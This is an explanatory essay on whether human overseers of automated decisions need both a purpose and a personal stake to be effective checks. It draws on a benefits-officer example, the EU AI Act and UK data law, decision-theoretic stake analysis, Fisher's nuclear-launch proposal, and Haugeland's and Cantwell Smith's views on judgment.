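# Must an overseer have something to lose? The purpose-and-stake condition for human oversight

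## What the condition says and what it adds to other requirements

In human oversight, a person monitors a machine or other people's decisions and has the power to stop or correct what goes wrong. Hospitals, banks, police forces and welfare agencies rely on it, and European law requires it for high-risk uses of artificial intelligence (AI). But overseers often approve bad outputs because they are busy, they trust the machine, or nobody would notice if they stopped looking. Under the purpose-and-stake condition, which is one account of what effective oversight requires, a person is a real check only if they are trying to catch errors and stand to lose something when they miss one.

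Suppose an AI system reads each application to a welfare agency and recommends that the agency grant or refuse support. A benefits officer approves 200 of these recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. The officer can override any of them by pressing a button on the screen. When a recommendation is wrong, a claimant may go without rent money, or the agency may pay someone it should not have paid. Nobody traces the mistake back to the officer or asks about it, and nothing happens to the officer. This leaves open whether the officer is trying to get the cases right, since someone with nothing to lose may still care a great deal.

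### Real checks and rubber stamps

An overseer, or checker, is a person or thing whose job is to examine decisions or outputs and stop or correct the bad ones. Writers on AI usually use the term more narrowly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence its operations or effects. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and use "oversight" mainly for later review and for policy. Some of the officer's work would count as control in their vocabulary. They also describe how such work goes wrong when a human's job is to approve a decision the computer has already made, which gives the process only a "veneer" of oversight.

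An overseer is a real check, or "load-bearing" in engineering terms, if removing them and leaving the rest of the process unchanged would let through errors they used to stop. A rubber stamp is a check that exists on paper but changes almost no outcomes, however many are wrong.

Suppose 10 of the 200 recommendations the officer reviews each day are wrong. An officer who catches six of them is a real check by the removal test, because without the officer all 10 errors would go out. But if the same officer wrongly reverses nine of the 190 good recommendations, the agency sends out 13 errors a day (the four missed and the nine new ones), three more than the machine alone would. So a real check can still make things worse overall, and anyone using the test should count both the errors the officer misses and the ones the officer adds.

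How often an overseer agrees with the machine is not enough to judge the quality of the oversight. In the example, a perfect officer would agree with 190 recommendations out of 200, or 95%. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices data protection in the EU's own institutions, cites a real case with the same figure. Outside auditors of Viogén, a Spanish algorithm for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. That rate is worrying if the algorithm is often wrong, but reassuring if it is wrong 5% of the time and the police can tell which recommendations are wrong.

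Better evidence comes from comparing results with and without the overseer. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, lists this measure. Another way is to plant errors. Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then shows screeners which ones they missed. A welfare agency could similarly add a few bad recommendations to an officer's queue, as long as it removed them before they reached a claimant. Planted errors matter most where real ones are rare, because a careful overseer of a nearly perfect system will change nothing on most days and could be mistaken for a rubber stamp.

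The phrase "leave the rest of the process as it is" limits the test to measuring what the officer contributes to the agency's current process. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect human reviewers to catch any remaining errors. In such an organisation, removing the reviewers might push managers to fix the system, and fewer errors would then follow than the test predicts. The test does not assess whether the agency should have built the process that way.

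### The condition and its four strengths

Stated exactly, the condition has two parts. An overseer is a real check only if:

- **Purpose:** the overseer is trying to find out whether the thing checked is right; and
- **Stake:** the overseer bears some consequence of checking badly.

"Only if" makes purpose and stake necessary but not sufficient. An officer with good motives and a job at risk will still miss errors if she has only twenty seconds for each case. An overseer can also meet one condition without the other. A retired volunteer who reviews old refusals out of concern for the claimants has the purpose but nothing to lose. An officer who faces a reprimand for every missed error has a stake, but he lacks the purpose if he fills in the form only to protect himself from blame. What an overseer might lose ranges from money to reputation, and the different losses do not all encourage the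 same behaviour.

The condition has no known founding text and combines ideas from several fields. Economists contributed the idea that people take less care when others bear the consequences. Moral and legal philosophers contributed the idea that those who judge should be open to judgment themselves. Psychologists have studied how people make decisions they expect to have to explain. The demand that an overseer should intend to do the job appears in recent work on AI.

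The condition comes from more than one field, so it is easy to slide from one claim to another. An economist and a philosopher may both say that an overseer needs something to lose, yet disagree about what would prove them wrong. The legal scholar Jake Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), finds the same problem across writing on human oversight. Writers have wanted oversight to improve performance, preserve human agency and give someone responsibility, and many treat it as one generic thing. It helps to separate four versions of the condition.

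| Version | What it means for the benefits officer | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | An officer without a purpose and a stake is not a check at all, because both are part of what "check" means | One clear case of a checker who lacks one of them and is plainly still a check |
| Reliability | The officer may catch errors for a while, but people in that position do not keep it up | Checkers who lack one of them and go on stopping errors for years |
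| Legitimacy | Even an officer who catches every error has no standing to settle other people's claims while risking nothing | A good moral reason to accept judgments from people shielded from the consequences |
| Helpfulness | The officer would check better with a purpose and a stake, as they would with more time | Evidence that these make no difference, or make checking worse |

The conceptual version is the boldest, and the removal test counts against it. That test refers only to errors stopped, so anyone who accepts it has already allowed that a real check can have no motive and nothing to lose. A defender has to show that checking involves more than stopping errors. Suppose an officer overrides a random tenth of recommendations in order to look busy. On an average day, the officer stops one of the 10 errors and reverses 19 good recommendations. Removing the officer would let that one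 error through, yet few people would call what the officer does checking, because the officer never tries to find out which cases are wrong. This gives some support to including purpose in the concept, but not stake, since a fine or a reprimand is no part of trying to find out which cases are wrong.

The two halves of the condition may therefore differ in strength. Someone can consistently think that purpose is part of what makes something a check and that stake is merely useful. Unlike the other versions, the legitimacy version cannot be refuted by figures on error rates, because a perfectly accurate officer could still lack the right to decide.

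### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

Much of what makes an overseer effective has nothing to do with what they might lose. Sterz and colleagues start from the view that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The first requirement is causal power, which means the overseer must be able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks this power if the stop button does not work, or if everyone in the workplace ignores what the overseer does. The benefits officer has causal power as long as an override changes the payment.

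An overseer also needs epistemic access, meaning a rough but sufficient understanding of what the system is doing, what the risk is and which action would avert it. The officer has two minutes per application and perhaps cannot see the documents behind a recommendation, so they could easily lack this understanding even with full formal power.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the overseer's ability to decide on any course open to them and then follow through. Lack of sleep or tedium can destroy it. They describe a job monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles where so little happens that no normal person could stay focused. Giving two hundred similar approvals a day may be nearly as tedious.

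The remaining condition is fitting intentions. The overseer must intend to mitigate risks, while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and others. An overseer who is unmotivated or has conflicting interests can fail this condition, and a malicious one can actively cause harm. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist in charge of a university admissions system who overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has power, knowledge and self-control, and uses all of them to discriminate.

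On the account that Sterz and colleagues adopt, a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible. They therefore treat effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. "Responsibility" here describes what a person is able to know and do. It does not imply that anyone will hold them to account, and Sterz and colleagues warn readers not to treat it as a legal definition. The benefits officer, for example, could be morally responsible in this sense for a wrongful refusal even if they never heard about it again.

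Purpose is close to their condition of fitting intentions. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, is an example of what happens without it. Its software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. In principle the staff understood the system and had the power to override it, but they were working towards a different goal. They may also have had something to lose, since an employee who stopped to check would fall behind on the targets. A stake therefore does not automatically favour accuracy.

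Purpose and fitting intentions are not quite the same. A soft-hearted officer might override every refusal so that no one in need goes without. That officer intends to reduce a risk, so showing that the intention does not fit the role would take an argument about "suitable" weight. The purpose condition rules the officer out without that argument, because the officer is not trying to find out whether the refusals are right.

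Stake has no such counterpart among the four conditions. The nearest thing is accountability, which Sterz and colleagues understand as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. They list it among sixteen factors that may help or hinder oversight, alongside training, exhaustion and time pressure. They expect it to support knowledge and self-control, but they mark it as both a help and a hindrance to intentions, because an overseer who has to justify every override may decide not to make any. It is the only one of the sixteen factors marked both ways. These expectations rest on reasoning, and Sterz and colleagues say that some of the links between factors and conditions need considerable empirical research.

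This makes stake the disputed addition. If the four conditions are enough, then an officer who meets all of them and has nothing to lose is an effective overseer, and the stake condition is false as a general requirement. Its defenders' best reply is to grant that the four conditions are sufficient on any given day but argue that they will not last without a stake. Good intentions can wear away, and Sterz and colleagues themselves discuss "learned carelessness", which may set in when a reliable system runs for a long while without bad results. Defenders who argue this way give up the conceptual version of the stake condition for the reliability version, and the dispute becomes one about evidence.

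A newer definition changes little. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is the removal test applied to harms instead of errors. Their framework came out of the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar. Langer and colleagues reported that the seminar's participants had also adopted the four factors of power, knowledge, self-control and intentions.

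In this definition, the goal belongs to the activity rather than to the individual overseer. An agency could arguably meet the wording by setting up a review desk with the sincere aim of protecting claimants, even if the people staffing it did not share that aim. Gaube and colleagues deal with the individual separately, by listing motivation among the human factors that need to match the task. Their definition does not mention personal loss. This should not be counted as a second, independent verdict against stake, because Markus Langer and Kevin Baum helped write both papers.

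### What the law requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, has two main provisions on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces), interpret the system's output, and disregard that output or halt the system. Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

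Of the four conditions, these duties cover power and knowledge well and self-control to some extent. Sterz and colleagues found little direct equivalent to fitting intentions in the Act, whose drafters dealt with actions rather than states of mind. The Act also has no equivalent to a personal stake. Its heavy fines fall on organisations that break its rules, not on an individual who checks badly.

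The Act comes closest to addressing the overseer's own position in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before a deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who took part in the verification, so someone could later ask a named person why they confirmed a false match. This provides a basis for answerability, but the Act attaches no consequence to a poor answer.

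In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments did not change Articles 14 and 26. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) lists no changes between Articles 11 and 17 or between Articles 25 and 27. The consolidated version in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also shows no change to the wording on oversight.

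Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the date is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that form part of products already subject to EU safety law. The Council of the EU text attributes the change to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. For some of the product systems, the European Commission may also limit the oversight requirements where other EU law gives equivalent protection. Tools for judging eligibility for public assistance count as stand-alone systems, so the benefits officer's agency has until December 2027 to comply.

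Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), special safeguards apply when an organisation makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects by solely automated means. A decision falls outside this category if a human takes enough part in it. According to a 2019 summary of European and British guidance by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reviewers must weigh up and interpret the machine's recommendation, not routinely apply it, and must have the "authority and competence" to go against it. When a person exercises the right to have a human review an automated decision, European guidance quoted by the ICO similarly calls for a reviewer with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

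The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since put the test into British law. Under its section on automated decisions, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers may specify by regulation which cases pass. The test is easier to pass for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as entirely automated processing if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them, so an override button that nobody ever presses would seem to be enough.

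For everyone else, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* puts most weight on whether somebody can truly affect the outcome before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to change it. The ICO contrasts this with a token gesture or "rubber stamp". It published its fuller guidance on the new statute, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a consultation draft on 31 March 2026.

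The benefits officer might well fail this test. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The warning concerns what the officer does, so an officer who examines each case carefully passes even if they have nothing to lose. The ICO's requirement of genuine assessment is close to the purpose condition, or at least to the behaviour one would expect from someone who meets it.

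None of these rules requires officers to have a personal stake, though they may acquire one through an employment contract or a professional body. Where the guidance discusses consequences for the overseer, the aim is to remove them. The ICO said in the same 2019 advice that reviewers should be confident they will not be penalised for overriding the system. The EDPS similarly says, in a document that expressly offers no legal interpretation, that operators can exercise agency only if they do not fear consequences from their employer when they override. An agency could protect officers who override the system and still discipline those who never look at a case, but nothing in the legislation or the guidance requires that discipline.

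## What a checker can stand to lose

Suppose one welfare agency disciplines officers who approve cases without reading them, and another disciplines officers who override the machine. Officers at both agencies have something to lose, but at the second agency the safest course is to approve everything. So the stake condition has to specify what overseers might lose and what would make them lose it.

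### Verdict and accuracy

People have a stake in the verdict if they gain or lose depending on which way a decision goes. A benefits officer who earns a bonus for every refusal has this kind of stake. People have a stake in accuracy if they gain or lose depending on whether they checked correctly, whichever way the decision went. The officer would have a stake in accuracy if her bonus depended instead on how many of her decisions held up in a later audit.

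The two are easy to confuse because they often reward the same act. When a claimant is ineligible, both bonuses reward the officer for refusing the claim. When the claimant is eligible, the refusal bonus rewards her for wrongly refusing it, while the audit bonus rewards her for approving it.

A stake condition is defensible only if it requires a stake in accuracy. An official who has taken a bribe stands to lose a lot if the decision goes against the person who bribed him, but that doesn't make him a better check. He can decide without reading the file, because he already knows which answer he was paid to give.

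Some penalties for error work much like a stake in the verdict. An agency may discover wrongful payments when it audits its accounts, but never hear from eligible people who gave up after a refusal. Suppose the machine has recommended refusing a claim. Let *g* be what the officer loses if she wrongly grants it, *r* what she loses if she wrongly refuses it, and *p* the probability, given what she knows, that the claimant is eligible. On average, granting costs her (1 − *p*) × *g* and refusing costs her *p* × *r*. She therefore does best to grant only when

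*p* > *g* / (*g* + *r*).

If a checker loses as much from a wrongful grant as from a wrongful refusal, she should grant a claim whenever the claimant is more likely than not to be eligible. If a wrongful grant costs her £90 and a wrongful refusal £10, she should grant only when she is more than 90% sure. If wrongful refusals cost her nothing, she can refuse everyone and never pay a penalty.

Now suppose she also loses an amount *v* every time she grants a claim, rightly or wrongly. This pure stake in the verdict raises her threshold for granting to (*g* + *v*) / (*g* + *r*). Once *v* is as large as *r*, her best policy is never to grant a claim, however strong the evidence.

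A checker's threshold is how suspicious they must be before they intervene, and their sensitivity is how well they can tell errors from correct outputs. Either kind of stake can move the officer's threshold, but only a stake in accuracy gives her a reason to improve her sensitivity. If *g* and *r* are both £50 and the claimant is as likely to be eligible as not, either answer costs her £25 on average. If the file would show her for certain whether the claimant is eligible, reading it is worth £25 to her. An officer whose only stake is a bonus for refusals gains nothing by reading it.

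"Checking correctly" can mean reaching the right answer or doing the work properly. A careful officer may accept a forged payslip that nobody could have spotted, and a careless one may guess right. If an agency penalises wrong answers, it will sometimes punish bad luck. If it penalises poor work instead, it has to watch how officers work and may end up rewarding tidy paperwork. Either penalty gives officers a stake in accuracy, as long as it does not depend on whether they granted or refused.

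### Forms of loss

Shared fate means that a checker's error hurts the checker too. This is why Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, want helicopter repairers to be ready to take random flights on the machines they maintain. Shared fate needs no auditor, because a rotor failure harms the mechanic directly. But the risk is lopsided, since a mechanic may die after passing a faulty helicopter but is in no danger after grounding a sound one.

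Sanctions include dismissal, fines, loss of a licence and legal liability. They work only if someone discovers the error, traces it to the checker and acts on it. If an agency re-examines one decision in 50 and fines officers £100 for each mistake it finds, a mistake costs an officer £2 on average.

An officer's reputation also depends on other people finding out what she did, though none of them needs the authority to punish her. Concern for her reputation will not make her more accurate if her colleagues admire speed or toughness, and she can earn a reputation for accuracy only among people who can tell when she was right.

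A checker is answerable if others may demand reasons for their decisions, with or without a penalty. The only loss may be the embarrassment of having no good answer. An agency can ask for reasons for both grants and refusals. If it asks only about overrides, answerability gives the checker a stake in the verdict, which is the danger Sterz and colleagues saw in accountability.

### Guilt and agent-regret

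An overseer may also suffer just from knowing what they did. In his essay "Moral Luck", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Anyone can regret the death, but only the driver can regret having killed the child. Williams called this agent-regret. Wojtowicz explains in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* that it differs from guilt, which is a response to wrongdoing. An officer who approved a wrongful refusal without reading the file would have reason to feel guilty. If she read it carefully and still missed the error, she might feel agent-regret.

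The loss can be severe. Wojtowicz discusses a real driver, given the pseudonym Patricia, who killed a motorcyclist after the sun blinded her. She asked the state's attorney to put her in prison, and she could not stand hearing friends call it "just an accident". The motorcyclist's family also took her to court, but fear of a penalty cannot explain why she asked to go to prison.

*Bernard Williams on regarding one's own action purely externally* (Wojtowicz, 2018) attributes to Williams the view that a person who feels agent-regret may still need to make amends after an insurer has paid the victim, whereas someone with ordinary regret would be content with the payout. So an employer that pays for its reviewers' mistakes does not remove everything the reviewers could lose.

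People can avoid this regret, though, by taking what Williams called an external view of their own actions. In Wojtowicz's example, Maddie breaks a friend's vase and says what a shame it is that the vase got smashed, as if somebody else had done it. An overseer may be tempted to take this view when approving a refusal, because a machine proposed it. An override is more clearly the overseer's own act, so regret may weigh more heavily on overrides and bias the overseer towards approval.

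Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, questions whether agent-regret makes sense, given that the person caused the harm without being morally responsible for it. Expecting to feel regret can make someone careful even if the feeling is irrational. But the benefits officer never learns which of her decisions were wrong, so she has little to regret. And if the prospect of regret counts as a stake, anyone who cares about the claimants already has one.

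### Six hard cases

The table sets out what six checkers stand to lose and whether each passes the removal test for a real check.

| Checker | What they could lose by checking badly | Pull towards one verdict | Real check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic who must fly in the helicopter he repaired | His life, and perhaps his licence | Towards grounding it | Yes, if he has the skill to find the fault |
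| Anonymous journal referee | Some standing with the editor | Strong if the paper helps or threatens the referee's own work | Often |
| Juror | The respect of fellow jurors | Weak, if the court has excluded people with ties to the case | Can be |
| Inspector on her last day before retirement | Her good name, and perhaps some legal liability | Towards whatever lets her finish early | Yes, if she works as she did the day before |
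| Reviewer whose employer pays every penalty | Whatever the employer passes on | Towards the verdict the employer prefers | Depends on whether the employer watches the work |
| Volunteer election observer | Standing with the organisation, and a share in a fair election | Strong if a party sent them | Only if someone acts on their report |

The inspector is the hardest case for the conceptual version of the stake condition. Her employer can no longer threaten her with dismissal, but if she examines the same boilers in the same way as the day before, she stops the same errors, and it would be odd to say that she is no longer a check. Her case doesn't refute the reliability version, because that version concerns how well people in her position keep up their work over time. A department staffed entirely by people about to leave would test that version more fairly.

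A journal referee is anonymous to the paper's authors, but the editor usually knows who the referee is. A referee who lets through a false theorem may lose the editor's good opinion, but only if somebody later finds the mistake. The referee often has a stronger interest in the verdict itself, since the paper may attack the referee's own theory or cite it with approval. Even so, a referee who finds a hole in a proof that the editor would have published is a real check.

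Jurors have less at stake. The law generally shields them from penalties for an honest mistake, and they may never learn whether they were right. Courts try to exclude people with a stake in the verdict, such as the defendant's relatives, but do not give the remaining jurors a stake in accuracy. Jurors come closest to answering for their judgment during deliberation, when other jurors can press them for reasons. A juror who notices a gap in the prosecution's case and persuades the rest to acquit has still stopped an error.

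An employer that pays every penalty for its reviewers' mistakes has a stake in accuracy and a reason to supervise them. If it retrains or dismisses those who miss too much, the reviewers have a stake as well. But the employer may find that paying an occasional penalty is cheaper than slowing the work down. Its reviewers then have good reason to hurry, and they risk only their peace of mind by doing so.

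The election observer complicates the claim that only accuracy matters. An observer from a political party has a strong stake in the verdict, and will look hard for miscounts that hurt the party while perhaps ignoring those that help it. Two observers from rival parties may catch both kinds between them, so their opposed stakes can provide a real check even though neither observer would be safe to rely on alone. A non-partisan volunteer who votes in the same election is affected by the result along with everyone else, but one voter's share in it is small.

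### Fisher's volunteer

In March 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who specialised in negotiation, proposed giving the president of the United States something to lose before a nuclear launch. His essay, "Preventing Nuclear War", appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In the passage that Farber (2017) circulated as *Roger Fisher in The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 1981*, Fisher's worry is "distancing". A young officer follows the president with a case containing the launch codes. Fisher imagined the president treating nuclear war as an abstract question at a staff meeting and announcing, "On SIOP Plan One, the decision is affirmative." (SIOP was the American plan for general nuclear war.)

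Fisher suggested putting the code in a capsule and implanting it next to the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a butcher knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill the volunteer, whom Fisher called George, with his own hands. The president would have to "look at someone and realize what death is". Friends at the Pentagon told Fisher that this would distort the president's judgment, and that "He might never push the button." The United States has never adopted the idea, as Galchen (2025) notes in *Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?*

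The president makes the decision, but the knife is meant to make him check a conclusion he has reached in the abstract. He stands to lose mostly through the horror and guilt of killing an innocent man. He has to kill George before any launch, justified or not, so he suffers this if he launches and escapes it if he does not. In the formula for the benefits officer, George's death is *v*, the loss attached to one answer whether or not it is right. If *v* is large enough, the president will never launch, as the Pentagon friends feared. The proposal therefore gives the president a stake in the verdict, though George has a larger one and no say in it.

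Fisher's best defence is that the president's judgment is already distorted. In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, Slovic and Lin quote the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would risk his life for one suffering man but could not "multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million". Psychologists call this psychic numbing. A numbed president feels far too little of the harm a wrongful launch would do, so his *g* is too small. If killing George brought his sense of that harm closer to its true size, it would correct his judgment about the deaths he was about to cause.

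*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of the numbness. In the study, 2,957 American adults read a story about a ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. Among those who could end the war with a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6% chose to do so. Among those whose strike would kill two million, 27.6% did. Twenty times as many deaths lowered support by only four percentage points. This may be partly because many people reject any nuclear strike on principle.

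When the researchers also offered the second group the smaller strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". But 59 people across the two groups dropped their support for bombing once they saw both options, some because the comparison made them more aware of how many civilians would die.

Other results in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* count against the idea that feeling a death more keenly improves judgment. Support for a strike rose with the number of American soldiers expected to die in the ground war, and it fell substantially when the story did not mention their deaths. Concern for those soldiers made people more willing to kill civilians. With Fisher's volunteer, the same tendency would discourage a launch, because the president sees one person who will die if he launches and nobody who might die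 if he holds back. A procedure meant to improve his judgment would make both sets of deaths vivid, which would not require killing anyone. Slovic and colleagues recommend simulations and personal accounts that make nuclear harm vivid, along with time for deliberation, organised dissent and real non-nuclear options, but their experiments did not test these measures.

The knife would not help a president recognize a false alarm. In 1960, as Galchen recounts, a radar in Greenland mistook a moonrise for a Soviet missile launch. Having to kill George would make a president less likely to retaliate in such a case, but also less likely to respond to a real attack. Rose McDermott, a political scientist who co-wrote the Iran study, suggested to Galchen that leaders should work through a checklist, with questions such as how confident they are that an incoming attack is real. The checklist is meant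 to improve the president's sensitivity, his ability to tell real attacks from false alarms, whereas the knife raises his threshold for retaliating.

Moving the threshold may still be a good idea, because a launch cannot be undone, while a president who wrongly waits may have another chance to act. Fisher also wrote that exploding nuclear weapons would not bring victory, power or peace. If launching is always wrong, making a launch harder to order always pushes the president towards the right decision. But then he doesn't need to work out whether to launch, and a ban would serve the same purpose without involving George.

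The military news site Task & Purpose reports another objection, that the proposal would damage the credibility of American deterrence. Deterrence depends on enemies believing that the president would retaliate. They could exploit a rule that made him reluctant to launch regardless of the facts, but could not easily exploit one that made him more careful about the facts.

### The stake worth testing

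Fisher's president has a great deal to lose but no external reason to find out whether he is right. The stake condition is more plausible if it requires overseers to expect that checking badly will leave them worse off than checking well, whether the right answer is to approve or to intervene. That loss would have to come from something other than their own conscience.

The loss can be a shared fate, a sanction, damage to reputation or the discomfort of having to give reasons. It need not be as large for wrongly rejecting something as for wrongly approving it. The helicopter mechanic risks his life if he passes a faulty machine and only his employer's annoyance if he grounds a sound one, but he has some reason to avoid both errors. Only the loss the overseer expects matters, because a penalty that officers have never heard of cannot make them careful.

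This definition of stake leaves out conscience to keep stake separate from purpose. Otherwise almost anyone who sincerely tried to get the answer right would automatically have a stake, and requiring a stake would add very little to requiring a purpose. The retired volunteer who reviews old refusals has no stake in this sense, so if she keeps catching errors year after year, her case is evidence against the condition.

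## Whether a checker must care about the answer

The retired volunteer reviews old refusals because she cares about the claimants, but the purpose condition requires only that an overseer be trying to find out whether a decision is right. People do that for many reasons, including money. Some philosophers think nobody can judge a question without caring about the answer. If they are right, and if caring requires having something to lose, then anyone who accepts the purpose condition may have to accept the stake condition too.

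### Function, goal and caring

A thermostat's function is to keep a room at a set temperature, and it gets that function from the people who designed and installed it. If somebody holds a candle under the sensor, the thermostat switches the heating off, however cold the rest of the room is.

A contractor earns £4 for each file he reviews. He knows the agency has assigned him the goal of checking refusals, but he is working to finish files.

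An officer cares whether the answer is right if she wants it to be right for its own sake, and would still want that if nobody paid her or found out. Caring in this sense goes beyond the fitting intentions Sterz and colleagues require, since someone can intend to reduce risks only because it is their job.

When the instructions cover a case, all three can produce the same result. But suppose the agency pays a benefit to people who earn less than £1,200 a month. A claimant sends in a payslip for £2,000, and the machine recommends a refusal. She normally earns £1,000 a month, but this payslip includes £1,000 in back pay, which the agency's instructions do not mention.

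A program whose function is to compare payslips with the limit will confirm the refusal. The contractor will do whatever his contract makes worthwhile. At £4 a file, that means confirming the refusal and opening the next file. If the agency paid him £10 for every query, he would query this file, and probably many files with nothing wrong in them too. An officer who cares about the answer has a reason to wonder why the figure is so high and to ring the employer.

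A better contract would narrow the gap. If the agency paid the contractor only for decisions that passed an audit, he would try to get them right, and he would meet the purpose condition without caring about the claimants. But he would have reason to check only what the auditors check. If they too just compare the payslip with the limit, he gains nothing by taking the time to ring the employer. Caring therefore matters most for errors that neither the instructions nor the audit was designed to catch.

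### Haugeland on giving a damn

The argument that purpose requires a stake has three premises:

- Checking takes judgment, because no set of instructions covers every error.
- Judgment takes caring whether the answer is right.
- Only a being with something to lose can care.

The premise about checking is false for some checks. A program that rejects applications with impossible dates of birth stops errors without judging anything. The link between judgment and caring comes from John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith, and the link between caring and loss comes mainly from Hans Jonas.

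Haugeland, an American philosopher, wrote in his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language" that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lemelin (2025) explains in *Haugeland's understanding* that the essay is about what it takes to understand a text. One example is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammar does not settle whether the raincoat or the bathtub was wet, so a reader has to know what people do with wet raincoats. Haugeland thought that a reader must also be personally involved in life. He wrote that "only a being that cares about who it is" can care about things like guilt, folly or self-respect, and that "only such a being can read".

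Language models have since passed the tests of understanding that Haugeland described. ChatGPT told Lemelin that the raincoat was wet, and explained why the other reading would make the sentence confusing. According to Lemelin, researchers also now accept that models have beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, the leading test of this kind of common sense.

Lemelin still defends Haugeland. In his view, caring changes the skills themselves rather than adding something to skills that a machine shares, so a person and a model that give the same answer are doing different things. This may be right about understanding, but it does not help an agency that wants to know which overseers stop errors. If two reviewers flag the same refusals, removing either one lets through the same errors, whether or not that reviewer cares. Lemelin's defence could support the conceptual version of the purpose condition,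 but it gives no reason to expect that an overseer who does not care will miss more errors.

Haugeland's later work is closer to what overseers do. In Pagondiotis and Haugeland's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview published in 2006, he argued that nobody could be a scientist without giving a damn about conflicts between theory and observation. He also said that people can distinguish what they are told to do from what they ought to do, and he was confident that computers cannot. The officer with the £2,000 payslip needs both. Her instructions point to a refusal, but the payslip does not fit the claimant's usual earnings, and she will not ring the employer unless the mismatch bothers her.

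Sometimes scientists cannot resolve such a conflict. Haugeland said they then need a deeper responsibility, which is to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. In the Robodebt scheme, a reviewer with ordinary responsibility would have queried a doubtful debt notice, while one with the deeper kind would have been ready to conclude that the scheme's method of finding debts was wrong.

Haugeland does bring in loss here. In an essay on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, which Lemelin quotes, he wrote that taking responsibility means living "in a way that explicitly has everything at stake". He meant that a way of making sense of the world might die, and with it the person's sense of who they are, not that the person might physically die. Elsewhere he asked, "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?"

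An employer cannot give someone this kind of stake, because it comes from the person's own commitment. It can also bias the person's judgment. A scientist who has built a career on a theory stands to lose if the theory turns out to be false, and so has a stake in the verdict. Haugeland's responsible scientist is ready to give up the theory despite that stake.

### Cantwell Smith on reckoning and judgment

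Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, drew a related distinction between "reckoning" and judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used "reckoning" for what computers do, which is to process representations, often with great power, without being able to hold them accountable to the world. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes his definition of judgment as "a form of dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

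Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes an example from the book. Someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the computer does so. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick because it cannot distinguish the stick the person meant from whatever is in the drive. An engineer could make the computer check the stick's serial number, but then the engineer, not the computer, would have anticipated the trick.

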